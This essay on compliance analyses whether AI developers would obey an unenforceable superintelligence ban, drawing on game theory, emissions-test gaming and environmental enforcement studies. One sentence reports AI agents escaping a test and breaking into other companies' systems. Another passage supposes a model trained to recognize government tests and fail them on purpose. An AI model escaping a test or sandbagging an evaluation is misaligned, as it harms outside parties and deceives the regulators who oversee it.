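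So far the company has decided alone, but a real developer would also wonder what its competitors were doing. Suppose that two companies, each worth $1 trillion, must choose whether to obey the ban or cheat, and that neither can see the other's choice. A company that builds superintelligence first gains $300 billion. If its rival builds it first, the company loses $500 billion because its customers leave. If both cheat, each is equally likely to build it first. Any company that cheats has a 35% chance of being dissolved, which is an expected loss of $350 billion.

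A company that cheats while its rival obeys can expect 300 − 350 = −50, in billions of dollars. If both cheat, each can expect half of the gain and half of the loss, minus the penalty: 150 − 250 − 350 = −450. These are the results for one of the companies, and the other faces the same table:

| | Rival obeys | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Company obeys** | 0 | −$500 billion |
| **Company cheats** | −$50 billion | −$450 billion |

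If the rival obeys, the company does better to obey. If the rival cheats, it does better to cheat, because it would rather risk dissolution than certainly lose the race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies prefer the outcome in which both obey, but each will obey only if it has enough confidence in the other. With these numbers, the company should obey if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that its rival is cheating. (The table slightly flatters the law, since a company that had lost the race would be worth less and so have less to lose from dissolution.)

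How much the company can suspect its rival before it should cheat too depends heavily on the odds of punishment. If those odds fall from 35% to 32%, it should cheat if it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. If they rise to 38%, it should cheat only if that chance is above 80%. Above 40%, it should obey the ban no matter what its rival does. Below 30%, it should always cheat, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies cheat although both would be better off if neither did.

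An unverifiable ban is weak in this situation because regulators cannot catch companies that cheat, and honest companies cannot prove their honesty to one another. Having several competitors would make this worse. A company might trust each rival individually and still expect to lose the race to one of them. If it has four rivals and thinks each has a 16% chance of cheating, independently of the others, it should put the chance that at least one is cheating at about 50%.

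AI developers already describe their position in similar terms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which urged Washington to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios reports that the signatories, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, say no company can risk slowing down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". They were describing a world without a ban. A ban would add a legal penalty for racing, but unless companies expected the state to enforce it, the pressure they describe would remain.

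A more hopeful reply, which the petition also supports, is that many of the people building these systems are afraid of them. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Altman has said that OpenAI discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. He also said that the company paused its own model training after its agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems that July. Executives who believe that superintelligence could kill them and their families would value it at less than $300 billion.

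Sincere fear of superintelligence could make up for a good deal of weakness in enforcement. Suppose each company in the game would pay $200 billion to avoid the danger of superintelligence, and that the danger is the same no matter who builds it or how many try. With a 35% chance of punishment, a company would obey unless it thought its rival was more than 83% likely to be cheating, compared with 50% if it had no such fear. With a 25% chance of punishment, a company without this fear would always cheat, but a company with it would obey if it thought its rival was less than 50% likely to be cheating.

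It would do so only while the company thought its rivals might be obeying. If the company were certain that one of them was cheating, it would face the danger whatever it did, and the $200 billion would no longer affect the comparison. Its executives might even think their engineers were more careful than the rival's and conclude that building superintelligence first was safest.

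## The argument that they would meet the wording of the law but not its purpose

A company that suspects its rivals of cheating can try to keep up without breaking the law. It can ask its lawyers whether the ban covers the system it wants to build, and good lawyers can often find an argument that it does not. The company can then go ahead fairly openly, with a legal opinion to support it. Nobody has to destroy records or lie to an inspector, so engineers, auditors and cloud providers who might refuse to take part in a crime would have much less reason to object.

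Such a company may also practice symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, offices and tests that look like obedience while the forbidden conduct continues.

### How companies come to define obedience

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, developed the theory of symbolic compliance by studying how employers responded to civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate, but it did not define discrimination or list the steps an employer had to take. In outline, Edelman's theory runs as follows:

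1. Employers face a law with unclear requirements and no agreed measure of success.
2. To show good faith, they create visible structures, such as an equal opportunity office, a written policy or a grievance procedure.
3. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend the same structures to other employers, until every respectable company has them.
4. Judges, who need some way to tell good employers from bad ones, start to treat the structures as evidence of fair treatment.
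5. In the end, an employer may win a case because it has the structures, even if it still discriminates.

Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the companies that the law regulates help to create its meaning. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over that period. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the case depended on something inside the organization that a judge could not observe. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers defend against some harassment claims by pointing to a complaint procedure that the employee had unreasonably failed to use.

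The court opinions show what judges inferred, which may differ from how employers behaved. Some grievance procedures help employees, and we cannot tell from the study how many do not.

A judge hearing a case under a superintelligence ban could not observe the abilities of an unreleased system either. The company would come to court with a written policy on dangerous capabilities, a compliance office and extensive test results. If all the large developers used the same tests, a new and understaffed department might adopt them, and passing them might come to count as obeying the ban. Edelman's other condition fits less well, because the Justice Department has far more clout than an employee suing an employer. It can hire experts and demand internal records. But it would have to prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and a jury might hesitate to convict executives who had followed a procedure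 that regulators accepted.

### Narrow, unfinished or below the line

The definition in Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would leave room for dispute because it refers to human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A company might train a system that outdoes every human programmer and mathematician but is mediocre at law, medicine and history, and call it narrow. Such a system could still be very dangerous, because programming and mathematics are the skills it would need to design its own successor. Another company might divide its work among ten specialist models and add a program that sends each question to the right one. Each model would be narrow, but a user would hardly notice the difference from a single general system. Prosecutors would argue that the collection is one system, and a court would have to decide.

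The later version of the bill replaces one disputable phrase with another. If a ban covers AI that beats humans at most tasks, somebody has to list the tasks. Suppose a system beats humans at 60 of 100 listed tasks, and the company persuades the department to add 20 tasks at which the system does badly. The system now beats humans at 60 of 120 tasks, which is exactly half, so the ban no longer covers it, although its abilities have not changed. The company could also argue about which humans to compare the system with, since one that beats a typical adult at chemistry may be far worse than a professor.

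The sponsors tried to cover unfinished systems by including any that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. Developers often improve a model a great deal after its main training run by training it further on particular skills, connecting it to software tools and giving it more time to work on each problem. A company could stop before these steps and argue that the system was still far below the forbidden level. Whether the remaining work is easy depends on who does it, because fifty of the developer's own specialists might finish in a week what would take anyone else more than a year.

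American criminal law would help the companies. Courts may resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, and they can strike down a statute that is too vague to give people fair warning. Executives facing 20 years in prison would make both arguments. The sponsors want to punish attempts to "circumvent" the ban, which might cover the ten specialist models, but prosecutors would still have to convince a court that the company was evading the ban and not just doing something it allows.

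### What employers did with New York's hiring law

Employers in New York City have already had to decide whether a vague AI law applied to them. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly audit for racial and gender bias and publish the results if their software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment in hiring or promotion. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 of the required notices to job applicants.

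The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some did not use such software, and others had decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider could not tell these employers from ones that ignored the law. The study calls this null compliance, meaning that the public cannot treat missing evidence of obedience as a violation because it does not know whether the rule applies. The same could happen under a superintelligence ban. A developer that never applied to the new department for a charter might have no system that needed one, or its lawyers might have decided that its system did not count.

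Lawyers and auditors told Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, that many employers said the law did not apply to them because their recruiters had enough influence over the final decision. But recruiters often never look at the candidates whom the software ranks lowest, so the software effectively rejects those candidates. Some employers may also have read "publish" to mean that they had to show the audit to job applicants but not to the public.

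City inspectors also did not look very closely at the audits that employers did publish. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 of them and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The state auditors also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The inspectors, much like Edelman's judges, took the existence of a document as a sign that its contents were in order.

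This is only weak evidence about how companies would respond to the threat of dissolution, because the fines run from $500 to $1,500 a day and the department had to wait for complaints before acting. Still, the law shows how easy this kind of escape can be, since an employer needed only a plausible reading of one phrase and did not have to lie.

### Whether clearer thresholds would help

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a corporate lawyer thinks that much of the trouble comes from how a ban is drafted. Some campaigners want to prohibit any AI that could lead to human extinction, but the lawyer objects that nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. Companies would meanwhile meet the formal requirements and keep building, much as multinationals avoid tax. Multinationals can use audited books to prove that their arrangements are legal, and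 the lawyer guesses that they still do perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent.

The post recommends precise limits on the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources on a large scale and deceiving systematically. Companies would be liable for crossing these limits whatever they intended. The model is nuclear arms control, where inspectors work with specific quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. AI regulators would have a harder job, because an inspector can weigh plutonium, but "systematic deception" would need a test, and companies could argue about the test as they would about "a broad range". The lawyer expects politicians left to themselves to limit computing power, because it is easy to measure, and companies to then design around the limit.

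Readers who replied to the post disagreed about how much precise wording helps. One mentioned the former US ban on assault weapons, and the lawyer answered that it could work as law because it listed particular models, features and magazine sizes. Another reader thought the ban did little to reduce gun violence, because much of the list concerned how military a gun looked and so left equally powerful hunting rifles on sale.

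A reader in Tokyo suggested leaving the line vague on purpose. By this reader's account, Japan's tax authority decides for itself when a company has followed the wording of the law but violated its spirit. It publishes answers to companies' questions but does not consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. A company facing such an authority has good reason to stay well away from the line. The lawyer doubted that this would work in Europe. It would be even harder to combine with long prison sentences in the United States, where defendants can demand fair warning of what the law forbids.

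Others proposed starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as scientists learned more. That would leave less room for evasion at first, but it would forbid a lot of harmless work and give more companies a reason to fight the law.

Even precise tests can have a gap between them. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, prove a general result about regulators who can see only how an AI service performs. Suppose that a service must score below 50 on two tests of dangerous ability, one in biology and one in hacking. Model A scores 70 in biology and 20 in hacking, and model B the reverse, so each fails one test. If the company sends every question to A or B at random, the service averages

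(70 + 20) ÷ 2 = 45

on both tests and passes, although neither model is legal on its own.

The proof shows that regulators can keep out every illegal provider and admit every legal one only if every random mixture of illegal services is also illegal. Checklists usually fail this condition, because a provider can offset a failure on one item with a good result on another. Regulators could ban all such mixtures, but they would then also exclude an honest company whose single model happened to produce the same results. An inspector with access to a company's machines would be able to tell a mixture of two models from a single model, so the problem is worst for regulators without that access.

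### Two ways to beat a car test

Carmakers have faced a precise test for decades, and they found both a legal and an illegal way to beat it. In Europe, a laboratory measured each new model's carbon dioxide emissions, and thus its fuel consumption, by running the car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The European Union set binding emission limits in 2009, after about ten years of voluntary targets had achieved little. In the laboratory tests, carmakers met the 2015 target two years early.

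Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, which they gathered from drivers' fuel logs, company fleets, fuel cards and motoring magazines. In 2001 the average new car emitted 8% more on the road than in the laboratory. By 2017 it emitted 39% more. The official average had fallen from 170 to 119 grams per kilometer, a cut of 30%. Adding the gap back gives

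170 × 1.08 ≈ 184 and 119 × 1.39 ≈ 165,

so real emissions fell by only about 10%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement existed only on paper, the same share as in the Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising*.

Part of the gap probably came from driving habits and equipment such as air conditioning, which the test did not measure. But the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which suggests that engineers were designing for the test. The rules allowed them, for example, to prepare a test car with hard tires and a fully charged battery and run it at a favorable temperature.

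The gap kept growing until about 2015, although the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research group behind the comparison, had begun publishing such figures in 2012. By then the average driver was paying about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied. The authorities could not fine the carmakers, because they had obeyed the rules, so the European Union began replacing the test in 2017. Peter Mock of the ICCT (2016) expected the new test to cut the gap by only about half and warned that it contained new loopholes.

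In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market and found that they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and still attract enough customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognized the published test sequence and turned the pollution controls up for the test and down for the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. In 2014 they made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

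The scheme lasted nearly ten years. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, published tests showing that some Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen spent the next 18 months giving regulators false technical explanations before the Environmental Protection Agency accused it publicly in September 2015. The American penalties and settlements came to about $20 billion, and the worldwide cost has passed €33 billion, according to Euronews (2025).

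German courts are still dealing with the people involved. In May 2025 a court convicted four former managers, two of whom received suspended sentences. The trial of the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, stalled because of his health, the broadcaster DW reported. In October 2026 a court threw out Volkswagen's settlement with the former head of Audi (ntv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026). A month later, Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) described responsibility for the scandal as still unsettled.

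A company facing a superintelligence ban could learn from both histories that gaming a test is much safer than faking one. An AI developer would be acting like the European carmakers if it chose tests on which its model happened to do badly. If it trained the model to recognize a government test and deliberately fail it, it would be acting like Volkswagen, and a prosecutor who found out would have a fairly simple case.

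Outsiders uncovered both kinds of gaming because they could buy or borrow the cars and drive them. They would have no such access to an AI model that a company used only internally, so even the legal kind of gaming might go unnoticed.

### Changing the rule or moving away from it

A company can also escape a rule lawfully by getting it changed. New York City rewrote its definition of hiring software before the law took effect, after two rounds of public comment that included businesses. An auditor told Fleischer-Black that several employers then put their audits aside. People who worked on the European Union's code of practice for AI told the lawyer on LessWrong that the drafts grew weaker after each round of comments from the companies expected to sign it. This account is second-hand, and the code was voluntary, but companies would have much more reason to lobby over a ban that could shut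 them down.

Some New York employers also discussed leaving the city's candidates out of their automated screening, which would have put them outside the law's scope. An AI company could try the same on a larger scale by training its most advanced system through a foreign subsidiary. American courts generally assume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so whether a ban covered that training would also depend on its wording. A ban on deployment could keep the finished system off the American market, but it would be harder to keep out a chip design or a medicine that the system had produced abroad.

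### When a vague rule makes lawyers cautious

Vague rules sometimes make companies more cautious than the law requires. Banks that fear American sanctions often turn away charities working in countries such as Syria, even when the law allows the payments. Each charity brings in little profit, while a violation can be very expensive. The French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion in 2014. Regulators can also inspect a bank's records years later.

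In New York, caution led employers in the other direction. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year. An audit that revealed bias could lead to a much more expensive discrimination case, so the safest legal advice might well have been to publish nothing.

A simple model shows when vagueness should make an AI company more careful. Suppose regulators could measure ability on a single scale, the company could build a system scoring up to 120, and each point above 80 is worth $4 billion to it. Congress can either set a clear limit at 100 or use vague words that a court might later read as any limit from 80 to 120, all equally likely. Regulators might not examine the system, but if they do and a court finds it over the limit, the court will dissolve the company, which would cost the company $1 trillion.

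With the vague limit, each point above 80 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of losing in court. If an examination is certain, each point brings an expected loss of $25 billion and a gain of only $4 billion, so the company stops at 80. Going on to 120 is worthwhile only if the chance of an examination is below 4 ÷ 25, or 16%. With the clear limit, the company can go to 100 without risk. Going from 100 to 120 would bring in another $80 billion, but an examination would then certainly lead to dissolution, so the company stops at 100 unless the chance of an examination is below 8%.

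| Chance of an examination | Clear limit at 100 | Vague limit between 80 and 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Company stops at 100 | Company stops at 80 |
| 12% | Company stops at 100 | Company goes to 120 |
| 5% | Company goes to 120 | Company goes to 120 |

At 20%, vagueness makes the company over-comply, but at 12% it makes the company more willing to exceed the limit. Going to 120 then carries an expected loss of $120 billion under either rule. With the clear limit, the company can earn the first $80 billion safely, so taking that risk would gain it only $80 billion more, which is less than the expected loss. With the vague limit, no score above 80 is safe, so the company takes the same risk for the full $160 billion, which is more than the expected loss. Executives who feared prison more than their shareholders feared dissolution would become cautious at lower odds, while a company that expected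 to gain more from each point would become cautious only at higher odds.

Under a real ban, regulators could examine any model sold to the public, so a company's lawyers would probably insist on keeping those models well within the legal limit, perhaps further within it than Congress intended. A system used only inside the company might have closer to a 5% chance of being examined, and the same lawyers could approve a much bolder reading of the law for it.

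## Whether large firms obey rules that are rarely checked

Many factory owners, like an AI developer whose system only its own staff can see, have operated with little outside scrutiny. In the United States in the late 1970s and early 1980s, inspectors rarely visited polluting factories and rarely issued fines when they found violations. Regulators still believed that most factories obeyed the rules most of the time.

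In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington described polluters that seemed to obey rules mostly, even though regulators rarely checked them. Other economists named this the Harrington paradox. Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, quote his claim that polluters were "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". If firms weigh the gains from cheating against the expected penalties, as Becker proposed, those polluters should have cheated. If they really did obey, an AI company might also obey a ban that regulators could hardly check.

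### Good behavior as a way to keep inspectors away

Harrington's own explanation was that regulators remember who has cheated. In his model, as Gray and Shadbegian (2005) summarize it, the regulator rarely inspects a cooperative group of companies and enforces the rules much more heavily against an uncooperative group. A company caught breaking the rules moves to the uncooperative group and has to comply to get out.

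Suppose a factory saves $20,000 a year by leaving its filters off, and has a 10% chance of an inspection in any year. Inspectors do not fine a first offender, but they put it under strict supervision for five years, which costs it an extra $50,000 a year in fees, paperwork and staff time. The expected cost of cheating for one year is

10% × 5 × $50,000 = $25,000,

so the factory keeps its filters on. An outsider would see few inspections, no fines and good behavior. To get the same result from a fine alone, the regulator would have to charge more than $200,000.

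Norwegian regulators did work this way. Using inspection records from 306 firms, Nyborg and Telle estimated that a firm in the highest risk class would normally wait about 493 days for its next inspection. If an inspector had recommended closer monitoring, the next inspection came 241 days sooner. It is less certain that companies respond as sharply as Harrington's model predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory volunteers move between two inspection groups and found that their behavior changed less sharply than the model predicted. A simple model in which people calculate imperfectly fitted the results better.

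This system needs a regulator who can check thoroughly when it wants to, and a superintelligence ban might not have one. Strict supervision worries a factory owner because an inspector who keeps coming back will eventually find the filters off. If the new AI department could not detect secret training, it could threaten a suspect only with more fruitless visits. Congress could change that by letting the department station inspectors and instruments inside a company it distrusted. Even then, a company that expected to finish a superintelligence in two years might not care much about the supervision it would face in the following five.

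### What happens after the first inspection

A pattern similar to Harrington's appeared in American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces safety rules for employers, and critics have long doubted that it achieves much. Weil (1996), in *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?*, examined whether individual workplaces obeyed particular standards and concluded that the agency had a large effect on what businesses did, despite its limited resources and low profile.

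Weil studied custom woodworking shops that OSHA inspected between 1972 and 1991. Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues report in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* that violations in these shops fell most sharply after the first inspection and then leveled off. Earlier research on manufacturing in general had found that second inspections turned up only about half as many violations as first inspections. Weil's explanation was that employers have more to fear once OSHA has cited a violation, because the agency can impose much higher penalties for repeated or willful offenses and an injured worker can use the citation in court.

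These results suggest that inspections improve compliance, but they do not show that companies obey when nobody checks. The shops had many violations when they were first inspected. They improved after that inspection, and the improvement lasted even though inspections remained infrequent. The comparable event for an AI company would be a visit from an inspector who could recognize and record forbidden training.

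Frequent inspection does not always work either. *Assessing OSHA Performance*, Weil's later study of construction, found that large contractors faced a high probability of inspection every year between 1987 and 1993, yet the inspections had only a modest effect on compliance. One possible reason is that a building site changes from week to week, whereas a saw guard stays in place once installed. AI development is more like the building site, because each new model is a new project with its own data, code and abilities. Correcting one violation would therefore do little to prevent the next.

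Enforcement can also affect managers in ways that Becker's model leaves out. In *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, Scholz and Gray predicted from their data that a 10% increase in inspections with penalties would reduce workplace accidents by 2%. The probability of a penalty and its size had different effects, some of which were delayed. Scholz and Gray thought these results were better explained by managers reacting to problems that come to their attention than by managers continually weighing expected penalties. A 2% reduction is useful in a country with many thousands of accidents, but it would offer little protection if a single accident could cause a catastrophe.

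### What Norwegian inspectors found

Nyborg and Telle doubted that the Harrington paradox existed. They noticed that many economists who cited it relied on Harrington's paper or on his sources, which described American enforcement about 20 years earlier. One of those sources contained evidence of widespread violations. Two other studies of lenient regulators reported violation rates often far above 50%.

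They then examined the records of the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority, which gives factories permits to pollute within certain limits. At first glance, the records supported Harrington. Inspectors visited the 304 firms that had to report on themselves every year only once every 27 months on average. The authority considered prosecution after about 3% of its inspections, yet serious violations seldom persisted. But most firms were breaking some rule:

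| | Inspections, 1997–2002 | Firms' own reports, 1992–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 79% | 57% |
| Serious violation | 12% | 14% |

Over six years, inspectors found at least one violation at 93% of the firms they visited, and a major one at 21%. The permits also required firms to maintain equipment and keep an internal system for monitoring their own performance, and any lapse counted as a violation, so the 93% figure is not the share of firms that polluted too much.

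The authority usually sent an offending firm a warning letter and took no further action if the firm proved that it had fixed the problem. A firm that ignored the letter could lose its permit or face prosecution, and almost every firm that the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. The maximum sentence was 15 years in prison. In 2001 one manufacturer accepted a fine of more than €500,000 for releasing mercury into a fjord.

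Most firms corrected serious problems before they faced severe penalties. Of the firms that inspectors had marked for closer watching or possible prosecution, 76% were rated ordinary or better at the next inspection. Only one firm was marked for possible prosecution twice in a row. This roughly fits Becker's model, because firms often committed violations that carried little penalty and usually stopped when a severe penalty became likely. In *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) cautiously conclude that the paradox is a hypothesis, not an established fact.

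Nyborg and Telle's explanation also weakens the idea that these rules were rarely checked. An inspector may spend several days in a factory, interview any employee and examine its books and equipment. A manager would find it hard to hide a missing filter or years of neglected maintenance, even from an inspector who came only every other year. They contrast this with a man who pours hazardous liquid into a river for five minutes a month, whom an inspection every other year would almost certainly miss.

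A data center is as permanent as a factory, but a forbidden AI training run inside it may last only days or weeks. If inspectors came every 27 months and a secret project took nine months, the chance that a visit fell during the project would be 9 ÷ 27, or one in three. A later visit would help only if the company had kept the model or the records. Even an inspector who came during the project would have to look at the right machines and understand what they were doing.

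### Penalties as reminders and reassurance

Managers can respond to another company's punishment only if they hear about it. To test whether they do, Thornton and colleagues chose eight serious penalties that the EPA had announced in the second half of 2000. In one case, a vice-president of a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence after the company had let toxic metals run into the city's sewers for years despite 56 warnings. The researchers then telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at other facilities in the same states and industries, and 233 agreed to answer questions.

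Only 42% of the managers recognized the case from their own industry, although 89% remembered a fine against some company. When asked about such news in general, 63% said it had led them to act at some point. Most of these had reviewed their environmental programs, and about a third of all the facilities had installed new equipment. These are managers' own accounts, and the researchers estimate that only 10 to 20% had responded to the case they were asked about.

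Of the managers willing to guess how large the fine in their industry's case had been, 68% guessed too low by roughly a factor of ten. Managers who thought detection and a fine were more likely were no more likely to have taken precautions, though one would expect them to be if fear of punishment had been driving them.

Thornton and colleagues suggest that news of a penalty mostly has two other effects. It reminds companies that already intend to obey to check whether they are doing so, since an employee may have misunderstood a rule or skipped a procedure. It also reassures them that competitors are not getting rich by cheating. When the researchers told managers the actual penalty in the case, 85% thought it reasonable, and most of the rest thought it too lenient.

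Under a superintelligence ban, a developer might exceed the limit by accident, and news of another company's mistake could remind it to test more carefully. Reassurance that rivals are obeying would matter even more, because a company that suspects them of cheating has a reason to cheat too. But news can provide that reassurance only if regulators catch companies that cheat. If the ban is unverifiable, there might be no such news for years, and each company would have to decide whether that meant everyone was obeying.

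The typical manager in the survey also thought a serious violation like the one in their industry's case had a 70% chance of being detected. By then, the United States had been enforcing environmental law seriously for more than 25 years. Thornton and colleagues warn that their results are weak evidence about the early years of a new program, when explicit threats of punishment may matter much more.

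### Large companies and small ones

About 70% of the facilities in the survey had fewer than 100 employees, so generalizing from them to Google is risky. The companion interviews are more helpful here. Gunningham and colleagues talked to managers at 17 electroplating companies, with a median of 32 employees, and 17 chemical companies, about half of which employed more than 1,000 people.

Nine in ten of the electroplaters said the threat of fines and prison strongly motivated companies in their industry to obey the law, and 60% believed a company had to comply or close. The sewer district, the fire department or an environmental agency inspected each of them at least once a year. Most of the large chemical companies said fines hardly mattered to them. They worried about bad publicity, which might drive away customers or turn a town against their next expansion, and many did more than the law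 required to avoid it.

AI developers resemble the large chemical companies in this respect. They are famous and need permits for their data centers, and journalists follow them closely. Reputation matters much less to small, anonymous firms. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham later studied American trucking companies and found that social pressure was too weak to make many owners replace their old diesel trucks. New trucks were expensive, and few people could tell which company's trucks were polluting their air. A hidden training run would be just as hard to trace to its developer, even if the developer were famous.

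In the interviews, large companies also tended to think that inspectors concentrated on them while small companies got away with violations, and small companies thought the reverse. This illusion was useful because it made both groups feel watched. The United States has only about five frontier AI developers, so each would probably be right to think that the government was watching it. But its engineers would also know better than anyone how little the government could see.

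Gunningham and colleagues asked what would happen if the rules stayed in force but enforcement stopped. Most of the electroplaters expected their industry to get worse but said their own company would keep running its treatment equipment. They were less sure about buying more. One manager said that before writing a check for $80,000 or $90,000, "you'd look at what some of the other people are doing". Chemical managers expected their companies to carry on out of habit, but one at a large company thought decisions about new processes and upgrades would change, especially if a huge amount of money was at stake.

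Habit made obedience easier in these factories because the filters were already installed and someone had the job of maintaining them. An AI company's routine is to train a more capable model every few months. To obey a ban, its managers would have to stop doing that, and keep holding off as new chips and methods made the next model cheaper to train.

### What one fine can do

Managers may notice that a regulator has become stricter even if they forget individual cases. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated that one additional fine for water pollution reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds. A rate of 9%, for example, would fall to about 3%. Only one factory received the fine, so most of the drop must have come from other factories, whose managers had learned that the regulator was willing to punish.

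This finding can be true even though most managers in a survey could not recognize an important case from their own industry. A plant manager may forget who paid what and still remember that the state has started fining people. Shimshack and Ward also measured violations, whereas the survey relied on what managers remembered and said about themselves, and people often misjudge their own motives.

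Shimshack (2007) concluded in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review for the EPA, that monitoring and enforcement substantially reduce violations, both at the companies that regulators punish and at others. Enforcement can cut pollution even in industries where most companies already obey. But the research suggests that enforcement's effect on a regulator's reputation fades with time and has limited reach.

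The first successful prosecution of an AI company might do a great deal to make the others obey the ban. The government would first have to discover a violation, perhaps through an employee or a leak, and then punish the company severely enough to deter its rivals. If prosecutors settled for a small fine instead of dissolving the company, rivals might reasonably conclude that the threat of dissolution was a bluff.

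Threats alone may do very little to make companies obey rules. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports an experiment that Telle helped Norway's environmental agency run on about 2,000 importers of toys, electronics and other goods that might contain hazardous substances. The agency had hardly enforced the rules on these goods before. It sent letters to a random selection of the importers, saying it would now inspect more companies and might report serious violations to the police. When inspectors followed up some months later, the importers that had received a letter were obeying the rules no better than the rest.

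Audits worked much better than the letters. Of the importers audited the year before, 26% were in violation, compared with 41% of those that had not been audited. Because the agency chose the companies at random, the difference is unlikely to come from inspectors picking worse companies to visit. Telle suspects that the letters failed because companies knew they would get a warning before any punishment, so they could safely wait until an inspector found something. A ban with immediate criminal penalties would give AI companies less reason to wait, if they believed they would be caught.

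### The violations that nobody records

Harrington wrote only that factories were *thought* to be in compliance. Researchers usually learn of a violation because an inspector saw it, an employee reported it or the company admitted it. Violations that stayed hidden are missing from most data, and this selection problem makes companies look more obedient than they are.

The size of the error depends on how easily inspectors can see the violation. Mendeloff and colleagues mention an earlier study that asked inspectors whether they would have noticed various violations if they had visited a workplace the day before an accident. The inspectors put the chance above 80% for missing machine guards, but between 20 and 50% for most other violations. If inspectors notice a third of the violations of some rule and find one at 20% of workplaces, about 60% of workplaces are actually breaking it.

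In Telle's experiment, the agency visited some of the importers and asked others to fill in the same form themselves. Inspectors found violations at 54% of the companies they visited, but only 30% of the companies that audited themselves reported any. Since the agency had assigned companies at random, both groups should have been breaking the rules about equally often. The self-audits therefore missed at least 44% of the companies in violation (24 ÷ 54). Some of these companies may have misunderstood the rules rather than lied. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would face both misunderstanding and lying.

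Other researchers have studied what companies and cities do when they think nobody is checking. Many official air monitors in the United States run only one day in six, on a public schedule. The economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements, which also cover the other five days, and found that the air was dirtier when the monitors were off. Some of the difference may come from local governments, which issue more air quality warnings on monitored days, but somebody was still adjusting pollution to the schedule. *Profiting from Pollution* found that 36% of Clean Air Act violations were profitable even after fines, but it covers only violations that the authorities knew about, and companies paid no fines for the ones that were never discovered.

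Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales concluded that most fraud at large companies normally goes undetected. They studied what happened after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients had to find new auditors, and investors and journalists examined those companies with unusual suspicion. Suppose, as an illustration, that ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud at 4 companies in 100 and this extra scrutiny exposes it at 10 in 100 otherwise similar companies. Ordinary scrutiny then catches at most 40% of frauds, since some may stay hidden even from suspicious auditors. The result concerns large, listed companies with professional auditors, so it is more relevant to AI developers than the records of small electroplaters are.

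Selection can also make companies look worse than they are. The Norwegian authority inspected risky and suspicious firms more often, so its records probably overstate how often a typical factory broke the rules. Selection can distort estimates of the effect of enforcement too. If other companies respond to a fine by hiding their violations better, recorded violations will fall even though companies break the rules as often as before. This could explain some of the improvement that Shimshack and Ward measured, but it would take a great deal of new concealment to explain all of it.

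Years without a discovered violation would therefore be weak evidence that AI companies were obeying. Suppose an official begins by thinking it equally likely that some company is cheating and that none is. Suppose also that a cheat would have a 27% chance of exposure, as in the earlier example of three independent channels. If nothing comes to light, the probability that someone is cheating falls only to

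(0.5 × 0.73) ÷ (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5) ≈ 42%.

### Costs, gains and second chances

A ban would have a clear advantage over most of the rules in these studies because it would apply to very few companies. The Norwegian agency made about 50 visits a year, enough to reach 2.5% of its 2,000 importers. With the same number of visits, a regulator could visit each of five AI developers ten times a year. That might be enough to make them feel constantly supervised, as the electroplaters described, if inspectors had the access and expertise to find anything.

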